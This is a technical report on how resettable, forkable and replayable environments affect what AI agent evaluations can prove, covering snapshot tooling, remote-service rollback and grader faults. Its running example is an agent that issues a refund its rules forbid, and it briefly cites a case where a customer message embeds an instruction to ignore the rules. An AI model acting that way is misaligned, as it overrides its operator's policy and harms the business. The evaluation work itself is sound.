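# How resettable and replayable environments change what agent evaluations can prove

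## Resets, forks and replays, and the claims they can support

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it take actions, read the results and act again. Its environment is everything it acts on or reads from: files, running processes, databases, websites, other programs and people. Before an organisation lets an agent answer its customers or edit its software, someone usually tests it on a set of tasks and counts the successes. What such a test can prove depends in part on whether the evaluator can save, copy and restore the environment. With a copied database, the evaluator can give the agent the same customer order a hundred times. But a live website may change between attempts, and a human customer remembers the first conversation.

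Repetition matters because agents, unlike ordinary programs, can return different outputs for the same input. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next with no change to the system. The developer then cannot easily tell whether the failure reflects a defect, an unlucky sample from the model or a temporary condition in the environment. They add that current testing frameworks give limited support for controlling or replaying the random elements.

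### A refund that the rules forbid

For example, a customer-service agent for an online shop might have two tools that work on the shop's database, one to look up orders and one to issue refunds. Its instructions prohibit refunds on final-sale orders. When a customer asks for money back on a final-sale order, the agent looks up the order and reads the words "final sale". It then writes a short plan, concluding that the customer's complaint justifies an exception. It calls the refund tool, which records the payment in the database, and sends the customer a polite confirmation. The grader (the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded) compares the database with the rules and records a failure.

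*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the customer's message contains an embedded instruction to ignore the rules and refund in full. The widely used benchmark τ-bench also has the same parts, as described in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). In its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and works on a database under written policies. The agent passes if the database ends in the one correct state and its replies contain the information the task requires.

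The state is all the facts about the environment and the agent's context that can affect what happens next. In the shop it includes the order record, the list of past refunds, today's date if the rule has a deadline, whatever the customer intends to write next, and the conversation so far. The agent sees only some of this. Its policy is the rule, usually random, by which it picks its next action given what it has seen. A run is one complete sequence of agent actions and environment responses. Adapting Shah's notation slightly, one can write a run and its verdict as

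s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

where s₀ is the starting state, each a is an action, each o is the environment's response and y is the grader's verdict. In the refund run, a₁ is the lookup, o₁ the order record, a₂ the plan and a₃ the refund call. A cut at any point divides the run into a prefix and a continuation. Chance enters from both sides. The policy may draw a different a₂ from an identical conversation, and the environment may answer an identical a₃ differently, for instance because the payment service times out.

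### The operations

A reset returns the environment to its starting state before a new run, so the refund disappears from the database and the order is restored. A snapshot is a saved copy of the state at some point in a run, and restoring it lets execution resume from that point. A fork starts two or more separate continuations from one snapshot. If the evaluator takes a snapshot just after the lookup, fifty continuations can begin from the same "final sale" record. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) places its forks immediately before the simulated customer replies, so an evaluator can try different replies after the same history.

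A restore undoes only what the snapshot covers. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates records in a remote database and writes a local report on its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the updates in the database. Their system takes snapshots between tool calls. For remote services that it cannot copy, it keeps a list of compensating actions that reverse each change.

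Re-execution and replay both start from the record of an earlier run. In re-execution, the evaluator performs the recorded actions again in a fresh or restored environment that generates new responses, so a copy of the shop's database processes the lookup and the refund again. In replay, the agent runs again but receives recorded responses instead of live ones, so no database is needed. The record covers only what happened in the earlier run, so if the agent looks up a different order, there is no response to return. This is called a recording miss.

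Published papers use these terms more loosely. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses "replay" for what this report calls re-execution, with a check that every observation is reproduced byte for byte. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) uses it for any repeated execution under a stated configuration, followed by a comparison with the records. The second paper also gives the best reason to use the terms carefully, which is that rerunning an agent on a live tool whose data have changed tests something different from rerunning it on a frozen response.

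Replay fidelity is how closely a restored or replayed run matches the original, on stated measures. A replay can have high fidelity even if the model or service is not deterministic. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires the task, code and configuration to stay fixed and the program around the model to be deterministic. It also requires the recording to capture every outside response and scheduling decision that affects the state, and the replay to check each request against the record before serving the answer.

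### What an evaluator might claim

Suppose an evaluator has the transcript of the forbidden refund, and let F be the event that a run contains such a refund. The evaluator could be making any of at least four claims.

- The failure can happen. One run in which F occurs settles the matter, provided that the grader is right.
- It happens at a given rate. The rate is P(F | s₀, π), the probability of F when policy π starts from state s₀. Any finite number of runs fixes it only within confidence limits.
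- It never happens within stated bounds. The bounds might be ten actions at most, these 200 orders, this list of customer replies and no more than one tool failure.
- A given step caused it. Starting from the state just before that step, F follows more often when the agent takes its original action than when it takes a replacement.

Showing that an agent never issues a forbidden refund within set bounds requires more than showing that it rarely does. If the agent issues one in every 10,000 independent runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs will show none about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999 to the power 1,000 is roughly 0.905). Only exploring every possibility within the bounds supports the claim, and a single forbidden refund within them refutes it.

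To show that a step caused a failure, an evaluator has to change that step and run the agent from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that occurred alongside it. Shah argues, for example, that a call like the shop's refund merely carries out a decision made one step earlier, though the call itself looks like the cause. *ReplayRCA* tests a step by running five continuations from a replacement action and five from the agent's original action. The second set serves as a placebo, since an agent that gets another chance will sometimes succeed by luck.

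### How much control the environment allows

Theorists of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and reward, have formally ranked kinds of access to an environment. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) distinguishes a learner that can only restart from the beginning, one that can also return to any state it has already visited, and one that can query any state. Evaluators of language-model agents need a slightly different scale, from environments that nobody can reset up to those where the evaluator also controls randomness. States that no run has visited matter less to them, because an evaluator who writes a database and a conversation by hand still has to show that the agent could have reached that state.

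Without a reset, an order refunded in one run stays refunded, so the next run starts with the shop in a different state. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalises this condition for learning agents and contrasts it with the usual one, in which the learner can repeatedly sample its starting state. An evaluator without resets can prove that a failure happens by observing one, and can report how often it occurred across the situations that came up, but cannot isolate the failure rate for any particular starting state.

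Evaluators who can reset to the start can make claims about rates, because every run begins from the same s₀. They can also fairly compare two whole agents, or two versions of the refund rule in the instructions.

An evaluator who can fork from any visited state can support claims about which step caused a failure. In a deterministic environment, a reset is enough, because the evaluator can re-execute the recorded steps from the start and arrive at the same intermediate state. *ReplayRCA* reaches its comparison points this way. If the environment behaves randomly, for example because a payment service sometimes times out, the same steps may lead to a different state.

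Forking with all randomness controlled can support the claim that a failure never happens within stated bounds, because the evaluator can work through the chance outcomes one by one instead of waiting for them to occur. The idea goes back to Ng and Jordan (2013; first presented in 2000). *PEGASUS* describes a simulator that has no random number generator and takes random numbers from its user instead. The next state is g(s, a, p), where g is a fixed function of the state s, the action a and p, which is a number (or a list of numbers) between 0 and 1. A refund tool that fails one time in twenty would fail whenever p is at most 0.05, so the evaluator can supply 0.03 to see how the agent responds to a failure. Ng and Jordan point out that this gives the user more control than the ability to restart from any state. A physical simulation with resets does not readily provide it, but most software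 simulators do once they expose their random number generator.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots that left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. They took snapshots in 24 states of a benchmark whose tools fail at random, then continued each run with a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies had identical hashes (digital fingerprints) and identical random seeds, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers also saved and restored the position in the random number stream, all 24 matched.

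Randomness from the model is harder to control than randomness from the tools. Shah notes that the output of commercially hosted models varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove deliberate randomness. An evaluator who cannot make the model's output repeatable can still list possible actions and force the agent to take each one in turn. A "never" claim then covers the actions on the list.

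Stronger access makes only some hard problems easy. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) prove that returning to visited states makes some previously intractable learning problems tractable. Their proof assumes that the learner's candidate value functions, which score how good each action is, include the correct one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues drop that assumption and ask only for the best policy in a given class. They prove that learning then requires an unmanageable number of samples, even with the same access.

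### Where the operations came from

Software engineers and game-playing researchers developed these operations well before language-model agents existed. In the 1990s, model checkers explored every state that a system of interacting processes could reach, looking for deadlocks and broken assertions, but they mostly worked on simplified models of programs. Godefroid (1997), in *Model Checking for Programming Languages using VeriSoft*, applied the method to real C code. The state of a real program was too large to store, so VeriSoft searched without storing states, and a naive search of that kind repeats much of its work. On a textbook problem with four processes, the naive search explored 386,816 transitions, while a search that stored states needed 708. Godefroid reduced the repetition by skipping reorderings of steps that do not affect one another. VeriSoft also had an early form of controlled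 randomness, an operation that could return any whole number from 0 to n, and the search tried each value.

Visser, Havelund and colleagues took the opposite course with Java PathFinder, which they describe in *Model Checking Programs*, the extended version of a 2000 conference paper. They built their own Java virtual machine so that the checker could compress and store each new state and return to it when backtracking, which amounts to snapshot and restore.

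*Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes rr, a debugger designed for failures that are hard to reproduce and the clearest ancestor of replay. rr draws a boundary around a program, records everything that crosses it (mainly the operating system's responses and the timing of interruptions), and later runs the program again on the recorded inputs. During the second run, rr performs no file operations and supplies only the effects that the program saw the first time. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017), an extended report on rr, mentions that debugging backwards in time involves frequent checkpoints of the replayed state, so rr's users were combining replay with snapshots.

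In reinforcement learning, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) gave researchers Atari games with commands to save and restore the whole emulator. The best-known use of such commands is *Go-Explore* (2019), an algorithm that keeps an archive of interestingly different states, returns to one of them, and then explores at random from there. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reported a mean score of 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, against an earlier best of 11,618. But restoring states produced sequences of moves rather than a policy, and those sequences were brittle. The algorithm needed a second phase of training, with randomness added to the game, to turn them into a policy that could cope with surprises.

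### From a repeatable result to deployment

Adding randomness to a deterministic environment can show that an agent's high score depends on repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested an algorithm called the Brute, which searches for a good sequence of moves and repeats it. In the deterministic version of the game Asterix, where the same moves always lead to the same outcome, the Brute averaged 6,909 points and DQN, a neural network that responds to the screen, averaged 3,501. The researchers then made the game repeat the player's previous move, instead of carrying out the new one, a quarter of the time. The Brute fell to 308 and DQN only to 3,123. A refund agent that passes from one fixed starting state, with one fixed set of customer replies, may also fail when either changes.

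A score can also repeat perfectly because the grader makes the same mistake every time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks, however often they were repeated. In one such task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should check the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. An agent that does nothing passes because it leaves the database in the same state as a correct refusal would.

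Tests also differ from real use in other ways. A test usually stops the agent after a set time or number of steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a tighter limit understates what an unconstrained agent can do. Rankings may not transfer either. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six benchmarks in which the correlation between agents' ranks on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Resets are still useful, but a success rate measured from s₀ applies only to s₀, and extending it to customers' use requires a separate argument that they will bring the agent to similar states.

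The same difficulty arose in model checking. Visser and colleagues recall that a model checker had found several errors in the control software of NASA's Remote Agent spacecraft system. Programmers later introduced one of these errors into a related module, and the software deadlocked 60,000 miles from Earth.

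## Choosing what a snapshot must capture

An evaluator needs a full copy of the state to start fifty continuations from the moment the refund agent has read "final sale". For the shop, that may be a few database tables and a conversation. For a coding agent, it may include installed packages, a running web server and the current directory of a terminal. A snapshot that leaves something out often restores without any error message, and the agent continues from a state that never occurred in the original run.

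Engineers can save an environment at several levels: the application's data, the files, the memory of running programs, or a whole virtual machine. The agent's own context and any remote services have to be handled separately. Researchers built most of the systems described below so that agents could search for better solutions or produce training data, which requires very large numbers of fast restores. An evaluator usually needs fewer restores but is hurt more by an inexact one.

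### Application data

The simplest snapshot copies only the records that the application works on. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, point out that for an agent that only talks, saving the conversation log is enough. For the shop, the evaluator can export the orders and refunds tables and reload them before each continuation. Some databases have this built in. Neon, a version of the PostgreSQL database, creates "branches" that share their unchanged data with the original. Xu and colleagues report that each branch takes seconds to create.

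A copy of the data is easy to inspect and to publish with the results, but it misses whatever the application holds outside its tables, such as a list of recent orders that the refund tool keeps in memory. If the evaluator restores the tables and leaves the tool running, the tool may report a refund that isn't in the database. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, adds that even an agent that works mainly with data will install packages, edit files and start programs, none of which the database records.

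### Files

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to copy a whole directory at 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on its size. Coding agents often use the version-control program Git instead, but it covers only the project's folder. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that resetting this folder does not reset installed software, among other things.

Copy-on-write covers the whole disk without copying all of it. OverlayFS, the layered filesystem in Linux, is a common basis for it:

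1. Put the original files in a read-only layer and place an empty writable layer on top. Programs see the two layers as one set of files.
2. When a program first changes a file, copy that file into the writable layer and change the copy.
3. To take a snapshot, make the writable layer read-only and add a new, empty one above it.
4. To restore, drop the later layers and put an empty one on top of the saved ones. To fork, give each continuation its own writable layer over the same saved layers.

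A snapshot's overhead then depends on how much the agent changes, which is usually very little. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, an average step changed about 0.005 per cent of the file data. Copy-on-write can still be slow, however. Standard OverlayFS fixes its layers when the system attaches the filesystem, so programs with open files have to stop before a switch. Dong and colleagues modified it to switch layers under running programs in 0.19 milliseconds. OverlayFS may also copy a large file in full for a one-line edit, unless the storage underneath can share unchanged blocks, as ZFS and some configurations of XFS can. Evaluators without administrator rights can use BranchFS, the filesystem described in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026).

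Copy-on-write files reduce memory use only slightly. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reports that they cut storage for a set of computer-use agent environments by more than half, but cut the memory used by the programs running in them by only 11 per cent.

### Running programs

A file snapshot loses anything that exists only in memory, such as a running server, a half-completed web form or the variables that an agent has set in its terminal. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), a Linux tool, saves running processes in roughly these steps:

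1. Freeze every process in the group so that nothing changes during the copy.
2. Record how the processes relate to one another, along with their threads, processor registers and open files.
3. Write the contents of their memory to disk, then let the originals continue.
4. To restore, create new processes with the same identification numbers, reload their memory, reopen their files and let them run on from where they stopped.

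The relations between processes are easy to get wrong. *TClone* (2026), a paper on a system for cloning live desktops, gives the example of copying three related processes one at a time. Each copy becomes a child of its own original, but the copies should be related to one another.

CRIU saves a running program's memory but not the contents of its files. It reopens files by name, so the evaluator has to restore the matching versions first. Restoring only the files leaves data in the program's memory that is no longer on the disk, while restoring only the memory leaves the program working on files that have changed since the snapshot. Dong and colleagues therefore always restore files and memory together.

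Xu and colleagues timed one snapshot plus one restore for several tools, with different amounts of changed data:

| Tool | What it saves | No changes | 2 GB of memory | 2 GB of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | memory | 0.06 s | 1.4 s | not saved |
| Docker | files | 0.4 s | not saved | 6.9 s |
| Podman | files | 0.8 s | not saved | 12.9 s |
| Podman with CRIU | both | 1.7 s | 18.2 s | 26.6 s |
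| Waypoint (prototype) | both | 0.4 s | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |

Docker and Podman run programs in containers, which are isolated groups of processes with their own view of the files. Several well-known benchmarks, including WebArena and Terminal-Bench, use container images to reset their environments. An image is enough to start a run, because none of the agent's programs are running yet, but not to fork a run partway through.

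DAPLab's tool Waypoint combines OverlayFS and CRIU and also saves the terminal session. Many agents type successive commands into the same shell, and later commands depend on the current directory, exported variables and background jobs. Saving the shell process alone is not enough, because a shell is attached to a terminal device. DAPLab also released StateFork, a common interface for building an environment, running commands, and taking and restoring snapshots. It works with Waypoint, Docker, Podman, CRIU, the Firecracker virtual machine and gVisor, so an evaluator can compare the same agent on different kinds of snapshot without rewriting the agent.

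DAPLab compared snapshot methods using a tree search on Terminal-Bench, in which the agent repeatedly returned to earlier states and tried other actions. With Docker's file-only snapshots, the search did about as well as 20 independent attempts, which solved under 30 per cent of the tasks after more than two hours. With Waypoint, it reached that level in under ten minutes and then exceeded it. Podman with CRIU did worse than Docker, although it saves more state. DAPLab attributes this to both slow snapshots and missing terminal state that confused the agent, but the comparison does not separate the two causes. The second matters to evaluators because a failure caused by lost terminal state looks like a failure of the agent. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026) lists benchmark evaluation and debugging among the tool's intended uses, but the published results come from search.

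The Linux kernel marks memory pages that have changed, so CRIU can save time by writing only those changed since the last snapshot. After a restore, all pages carry the mark, so CRIU makes a full copy again. Guo and colleagues, whose Planarian system uses CRIU for memory and ZFS for files, clear the marks just before the restored processes resume. They also adjust a recorded date so that CRIU accepts the earlier snapshot as the starting point. With 8 GB of memory in use, these changes made the first snapshot after a restore 11 times faster.

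Guo and colleagues tested Planarian on recorded sequences of agent actions, so that every system did the same work. On nine system-administration tasks, with a snapshot after every tool call, Planarian added 1 per cent to the completion time, while full snapshots added 20 per cent. On 16 software build and configuration tasks, Planarian added under 3 per cent and full snapshots added 59 per cent. Planarian was built both for search and for users who want to undo an agent's mistakes, and evaluators can use its local snapshots directly.

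### Whole virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel, so a snapshot of the whole machine includes terminals, background programs and kernel settings without anyone having to list them. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly; Firecracker is the best-known example. To take a snapshot, the host computer pauses the machine's virtual processors, saves its memory and the state of its processors and devices, takes a snapshot of its disk, and then resumes the machine. To restore it, the host starts a new microVM from the saved memory, attaches the matching disk and resumes the processors. Firecracker's own snapshot covers the memory but not the disk, so the software that manages Firecracker has to ensure that the saved disk matches the saved memory.

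Dong and colleagues measured two microVM systems on coding tasks. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore it, and CubeSandbox took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. DeltaBox, their own system, restores in 1.86 milliseconds on average by keeping a frozen copy of the agent's process ready in memory. This speed is valuable in a search that saves after almost every step, where snapshots and restores took up 41.5 per cent of E2B's running time. It matters much less to an evaluator who takes one snapshot and starts fifty continuations from it. At E2B's speeds that adds about 22 seconds, which is worth it to avoid having to work out which processes matter. But Xu and colleagues needed 353 seconds to save and restore an ordinary cloud machine on Amazon's service, so fifty such cycles would take almost five hours.

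Running many copies at once also takes memory. Each microVM has its own kernel, and *BunshinRL* (2026) reports that in the WebArena environment, container forks that share unchanged memory had a peak memory use 43 per cent lower than that of microVM forks. Copies restored by CRIU share no memory, and a full batch of them did not fit into the server's 256 GB.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses copy-on-write for memory as well as files. It builds on gVisor, an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel for the programs running inside it. Because gVisor keeps the lists of processes, open files and connections, TimeTravelContainer can duplicate them without administrator rights or changes to the real kernel. All copies initially share the same memory pages, and the system duplicates a page only when a copy writes to it.

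The researchers tested TimeTravelContainer on chip-design software that is slow to start. Cloning a prepared session of one design took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 using the software's own save and load functions. For a larger design, it took 3.0 seconds compared with 185.7. These results do not show how the system would compare with a fast microVM. Memory savings ranged from 24 to 72 per cent, and shrank as the copies did more work. Like DeltaBox, TimeTravelContainer serves exploration, but an evaluator can also use it to fork any environment that takes minutes to set up. It is less suitable for archiving a failure, because when it writes an idle copy to disk, it leaves out the pages that the copy still shares with others.

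### The agent's context, and when to take the snapshot

The agent chooses its next action from its context, meaning its instructions, the conversation, the tool results so far and any notes or summaries that its program keeps. That program often runs outside the sandbox, the isolated space in which the agent's commands execute, so even a snapshot of the whole sandbox can miss the context. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate graphical interfaces. They store the task, the history visible to the agent, the current screen and a reference to the saved environment together.

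The agent's context and the environment match only between actions. If the evaluator takes the snapshot after the refund tool has written to the database but before the agent receives the confirmation, the restored database will contain a refund that is missing from the agent's context. The agent may well issue the refund again. Models can also request several tool calls in one turn. Liu and colleagues argue that the model has then already committed to all of them, so a state halfway through the turn has no matching context to continue from.

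SPROUT therefore takes its snapshots after each complete turn. Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish, holds back new ones and freezes the sandbox during the copy. The delay is usually small because the copying can happen while the model generates its next action.

SPROUT also shows how an evaluator can use a simpler snapshot. Each run has its own microVM, and every tool call is a command that must finish before the agent continues. The agent may not leave programs running in the background, so at the end of a turn, everything that persists is on the disk. SPROUT therefore saves only the changed disk blocks and the agent's context. To restore a snapshot, it starts a fresh microVM from the saved disk. The agent cannot, for example, start a web server in one turn and test it in the next, and the results apply to agents that work under the same restriction.

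Systems built for search often change the context on purpose. Planarian leaves the context as it is after a restore and adds a description of what happened last time, so that the agent can learn from its failure. *Returning to Development States* (2026) restores the machine but gives the agent an empty context, to encourage a different approach. SPROUT restores the matching context, then inserts a first step that the same model wrote after seeing why the earlier run failed.

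The inserted step makes a large difference. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 coding tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5 per cent in a single attempt on average and 85.8 per cent with SPROUT. It solved 49.6 per cent when Liu and colleagues restored the snapshots without the inserted step. For search and training, the aim is a higher solve rate. SPROUT used less than half the tokens of four independent attempts with this model, and in training a different model it cut the time per step from 3.77 to 2.28 hours. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent fails from a given point should use the snapshots without the inserted step, because that step changes the agent's situation, for example by telling a refund agent that its last refund broke the rules.

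### Remote services

None of these snapshots captures the state of a service on someone else's computer. Restoring a program with an open connection to such a service also causes trouble, because the service has already continued past the point in the exchange where the program resumes. Chai and colleagues close all network connections during a restore and let each continuation open new ones. That is harmless if the service only returns information, but not if the agent has changed something there, as in the Planarian example of the remote database and the local report.

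Planarian handles such changes with compensating actions. A proxy program passes messages between the agent and the database. When the agent sends a command that changes data, the proxy sends three commands in a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. The first saves the rows that are about to change, the second is the agent's own command, and the third records which rows it affected. To restore the database, Planarian deletes the rows that the agent added and puts back the old values of those it changed or deleted.

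The undo actions have to run in reverse order, starting with the latest change. If an agent changed an order from "delivered" to "pending" and then to "refunded", undoing the first change restores "delivered" and undoing the second restores "pending". The order therefore ends as "delivered" only if the second change is undone first. After the undo actions, Planarian restores the local files and processes. On 50 database tasks, the whole system added 3 per cent to the completion time.

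The method has several limits that matter in an evaluation:

- The current version handles only SQL database commands, and it rejects any command that it cannot undo. The agent therefore works with a more restrictive tool than it would have in use.
- It assumes that nobody else changes the same data. Undoing the agent's update could otherwise wipe out a colleague's later correction.
- Parallel continuations cannot share one database through the proxy, so Planarian blocks forked copies from using it. The evaluator has to run the continuations one after another, or use a database with branches of its own.
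- The result is equivalent to the old state for most purposes but not identical. A deleted refund may leave a gap in the numbering, for instance, and the service's own logs will show both the refund and its removal.

Compensation fails altogether once someone outside the system has seen the effect. An agent that has emailed a customer to confirm a refund can send a correction, but the customer has still read the first message and may have acted on it. Similarly, the shop can claim back a payment, but that is a second payment, and the customer and the bank can see both. A continuation that follows such a correction starts from a new situation.

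Sometimes nobody knows whether the effect took place. If the connection breaks just after the agent requests a payment, the payment may still have gone through. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running agents over long periods, marks such a request as unknown and does not resend it automatically. It requests a receipt from the service if the service offers one. An evaluator who restores the snapshot and lets the agent try again may pay the customer twice.

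Tests should send irreversible actions to stand-ins rather than real services. A stand-in for the mail server can store messages in a local file, and one for the payment service can write to a local table, so the snapshot covers both. The evaluator's findings about the agent's decisions still hold if the stand-ins respond as the real services would, and the evaluator has to show that they do.

### A procedure, applied to the refund agent

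The evaluator can choose a layer by working from the agent's task to the tools, in this order:

1. List everything that can affect the agent, the environment's responses or the grader after the fork. For the refund agent, these are the order and refund tables, the refund tool, the payment service, the outgoing mail, today's date, the customer and the conversation.
2. Replace whatever nobody can restore. The payment service and the mail server become stand-ins that write to the shop's test database. The date becomes a fixed setting, because restoring a database does not turn back the computer's clock, and a refund deadline might pass between one continuation and the next. If the customer is a program, its instructions and its side of the conversation belong in the snapshot too.
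3. Find out what remains only in memory. If the refund tool reads the database afresh for every request, nothing does. If it keeps a list of recent orders, the evaluator can restart it at every restore, provided that it would have loaded the same list at that point in the original run. Otherwise its memory has to go into the snapshot.
4. Choose the simplest layer that covers the rest. Here a copy of the database is enough, stored together with the agent's context.
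5. Fix the moment. The evaluator takes the snapshot after the agent has received the order record and before it starts to write its plan.
6. Consider the cost last. For a short run, re-executing the recorded steps may be cheaper than setting up snapshots. For longer runs it adds up: Chai and colleagues needed 11 to 16 seconds to repeat ten steps in a graphical interface, against about 3 seconds for a restore, and the repeated steps can turn out differently if a page loads more slowly. The evaluator should then check that a restored run behaves like the original before relying on any result.

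A small change to the agent can change what the snapshot must capture. Suppose the agent issues refunds through the shop's administration page in a browser. The login and a half-completed refund form may then exist only in the browser's memory, so restoring a copy of the database would not bring back the page the agent was using. The evaluator needs a snapshot of the browser process and its files, or of a microVM that contains both the browser and the shop.

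## Checking that a restored environment matches the original

After restoring the shop's database to the moment when the agent read "final sale", an evaluator can compare the order and refund tables with the saved ones, and they will probably match. The next refund may still turn out differently because a login has expired or the simulated payment service has drawn a different random number. An evaluator testing whether a particular step caused the failure can mistake this difference for the step's effect.

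### Where copies diverge

Most of the differences come from seven sources:

| Source | What could go wrong in the refund test | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks | The refund deadline passes between two continuations | Set a fixed date |
| Random-number generators | The refund tool fails in one copy and works in the other | Save and restore the generator's position |
| Concurrency | Two tools update the same order and finish in a different order | Run the calls one at a time |
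| Network calls | The payment service times out in one copy | Use a stand-in |
| Hidden service state | The refund tool remembers a login that is in no table | Save its memory, and test it with a follow-up action |
| Graders | Scoring overwrites the database before anyone has saved it | Save first, then grade a copy |
| Model inference | The agent writes a different plan after the same conversation | Use recorded actions to test the environment |

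Hidden state is easy to miss because automatic checks often skip it. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, runs models against simulated services such as a file system and a travel agency. Its checker compares only the services' public attributes. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran all 128 BFCL functions, compared the full state before and after each call, and found that 49 functions change it. One of these, the change-directory command, alters only a private attribute. An agent that moves to the wrong folder therefore passes, unless a later call depends on the folder.

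### Graders that change what they grade

The grader in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, computes the correct final state by resetting the agent's database and running the reference solution on it. It hashes the agent's data before the reset, so its first verdict is not distorted, but it never restores that data afterward.

In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), Chen's own scoring program read the database and graded 4,320 retail conversations after each session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the program compared the solution with itself, and even an agent that said goodbye without doing anything passed the database check.

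Chen corrected the scores by re-executing the recorded tool calls on a clean database. Database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. The four agents each lost between 24.0 and 33.6 percentage points, and these uneven losses changed their ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus moved to first, although its lead over the next agent was too small to be conclusive.

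The re-execution appears to have been accurate. All 33,402 tool responses matched the archived ones character for character. The 137 conversations that had ended at the step limit, and so had never reached the faulty code, kept their original database results. Chen notes that the matching responses are evidence, but not proof, that the hidden state matched too.

The τ-bench grader can also add the reference actions to the record of what the agent did. Chen cites a user's report on a public archive in which 1,523 of 2,334 airline records ended with such actions. In 58 records, the whole reference solution appeared even though the agent had called no tools. Re-executing one of these records would reproduce a solution that the agent never attempted. Chen avoided this by taking the actions from the agent's own message log.

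Chen proposes five checks that any grader should pass:

- Calling the grader leaves the graded state unchanged.
- Calling it twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state.
- The verdict does not depend on the order in which runs are graded.
- If the grader crashes partway through, it restores the state and reports the error.
- After a session ends, the environment still holds what the agent left, and the record contains no added actions.

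Three further tests use known answers. A run that achieves nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and so must an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer. Chen planted faults in three graders to test the checks, which caught 54 of the 57 faults that demonstrably changed a grader's behaviour. The three misses were the same fault, planted once in each grader, which hid the grader's own errors. The checks also did not detect a grader that accepts a required number when it appears inside a longer one.

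### The AppWorld audit

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports the most detailed test of whether agent runs can be reproduced. The test uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, including a phone, a music service and a payment service. Liu and Lu started with 147 archived runs of an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and tried to reproduce all 71 that had failed by running the archived code, unchanged, in a fresh copy of AppWorld. They call this replay, but this report calls it re-execution because no model took part.

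Each case ran twice under each of two settings, for a total of 284 attempts. The first setting followed the declared configuration, which included a fixed random seed. The second also reset the random-number generator to that seed before every recorded interaction.

Liu and Lu compared three things with the archive: the printed output; the 12 files that record changes to the apps' databases, saved before grading; and the grader's verdict, with its counts of tests passed and failed. A case counted as a match only if both attempts matched. The table gives the number of cases that matched, differed or remained unknown:

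| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Output, database and verdict | 42 / 29 / 0 | 68 / 2 / 1 |
| Database and verdict | 66 / 4 / 1 | 70 / 0 / 1 |
| Verdict only | 70 / 0 / 1 | 70 / 0 / 1 |

Under the strictest rule, resetting the generator let 26 more cases pass. The difference fell to four when the printed output no longer had to match. Of the 29 rejected runs, 25 had printed a different expiry time for a login. When Liu and Lu let the remaining code run, 24 of those 25 ended with the right database and verdict, and the other ran out of time. With the generator reset, the only two mismatches were in the wording of Python error messages.

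If a live agent will continue from the restored point, everything in its context should match the original, including printed text. The archived code runs the same way whatever the screen shows, but the agent reads the screen and may respond to a difference.

Strict matching also changes which failures evaluators can study. Under the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login matched, but only 1 of the 30 runs with more logins did. Only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions matched, and none of the 20 runs that used several apps did. An evaluator who discarded the unmatched runs would mostly be studying failures in short runs that used a single app. Liu and Lu did not measure whether discarding them would change any conclusion about why agents fail.

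The other four rejected cases printed the right output and received the right verdict, but their database records differed. Two databases can hold the same data but record the changes in a different order, so Liu and Lu compared the rows. The rows differed in the phone app's tables, including those for users and text messages. Both attempts under the same setting produced the same rows. The verdict still matched because the grader checks the task's requirements and doesn't check most of the database.

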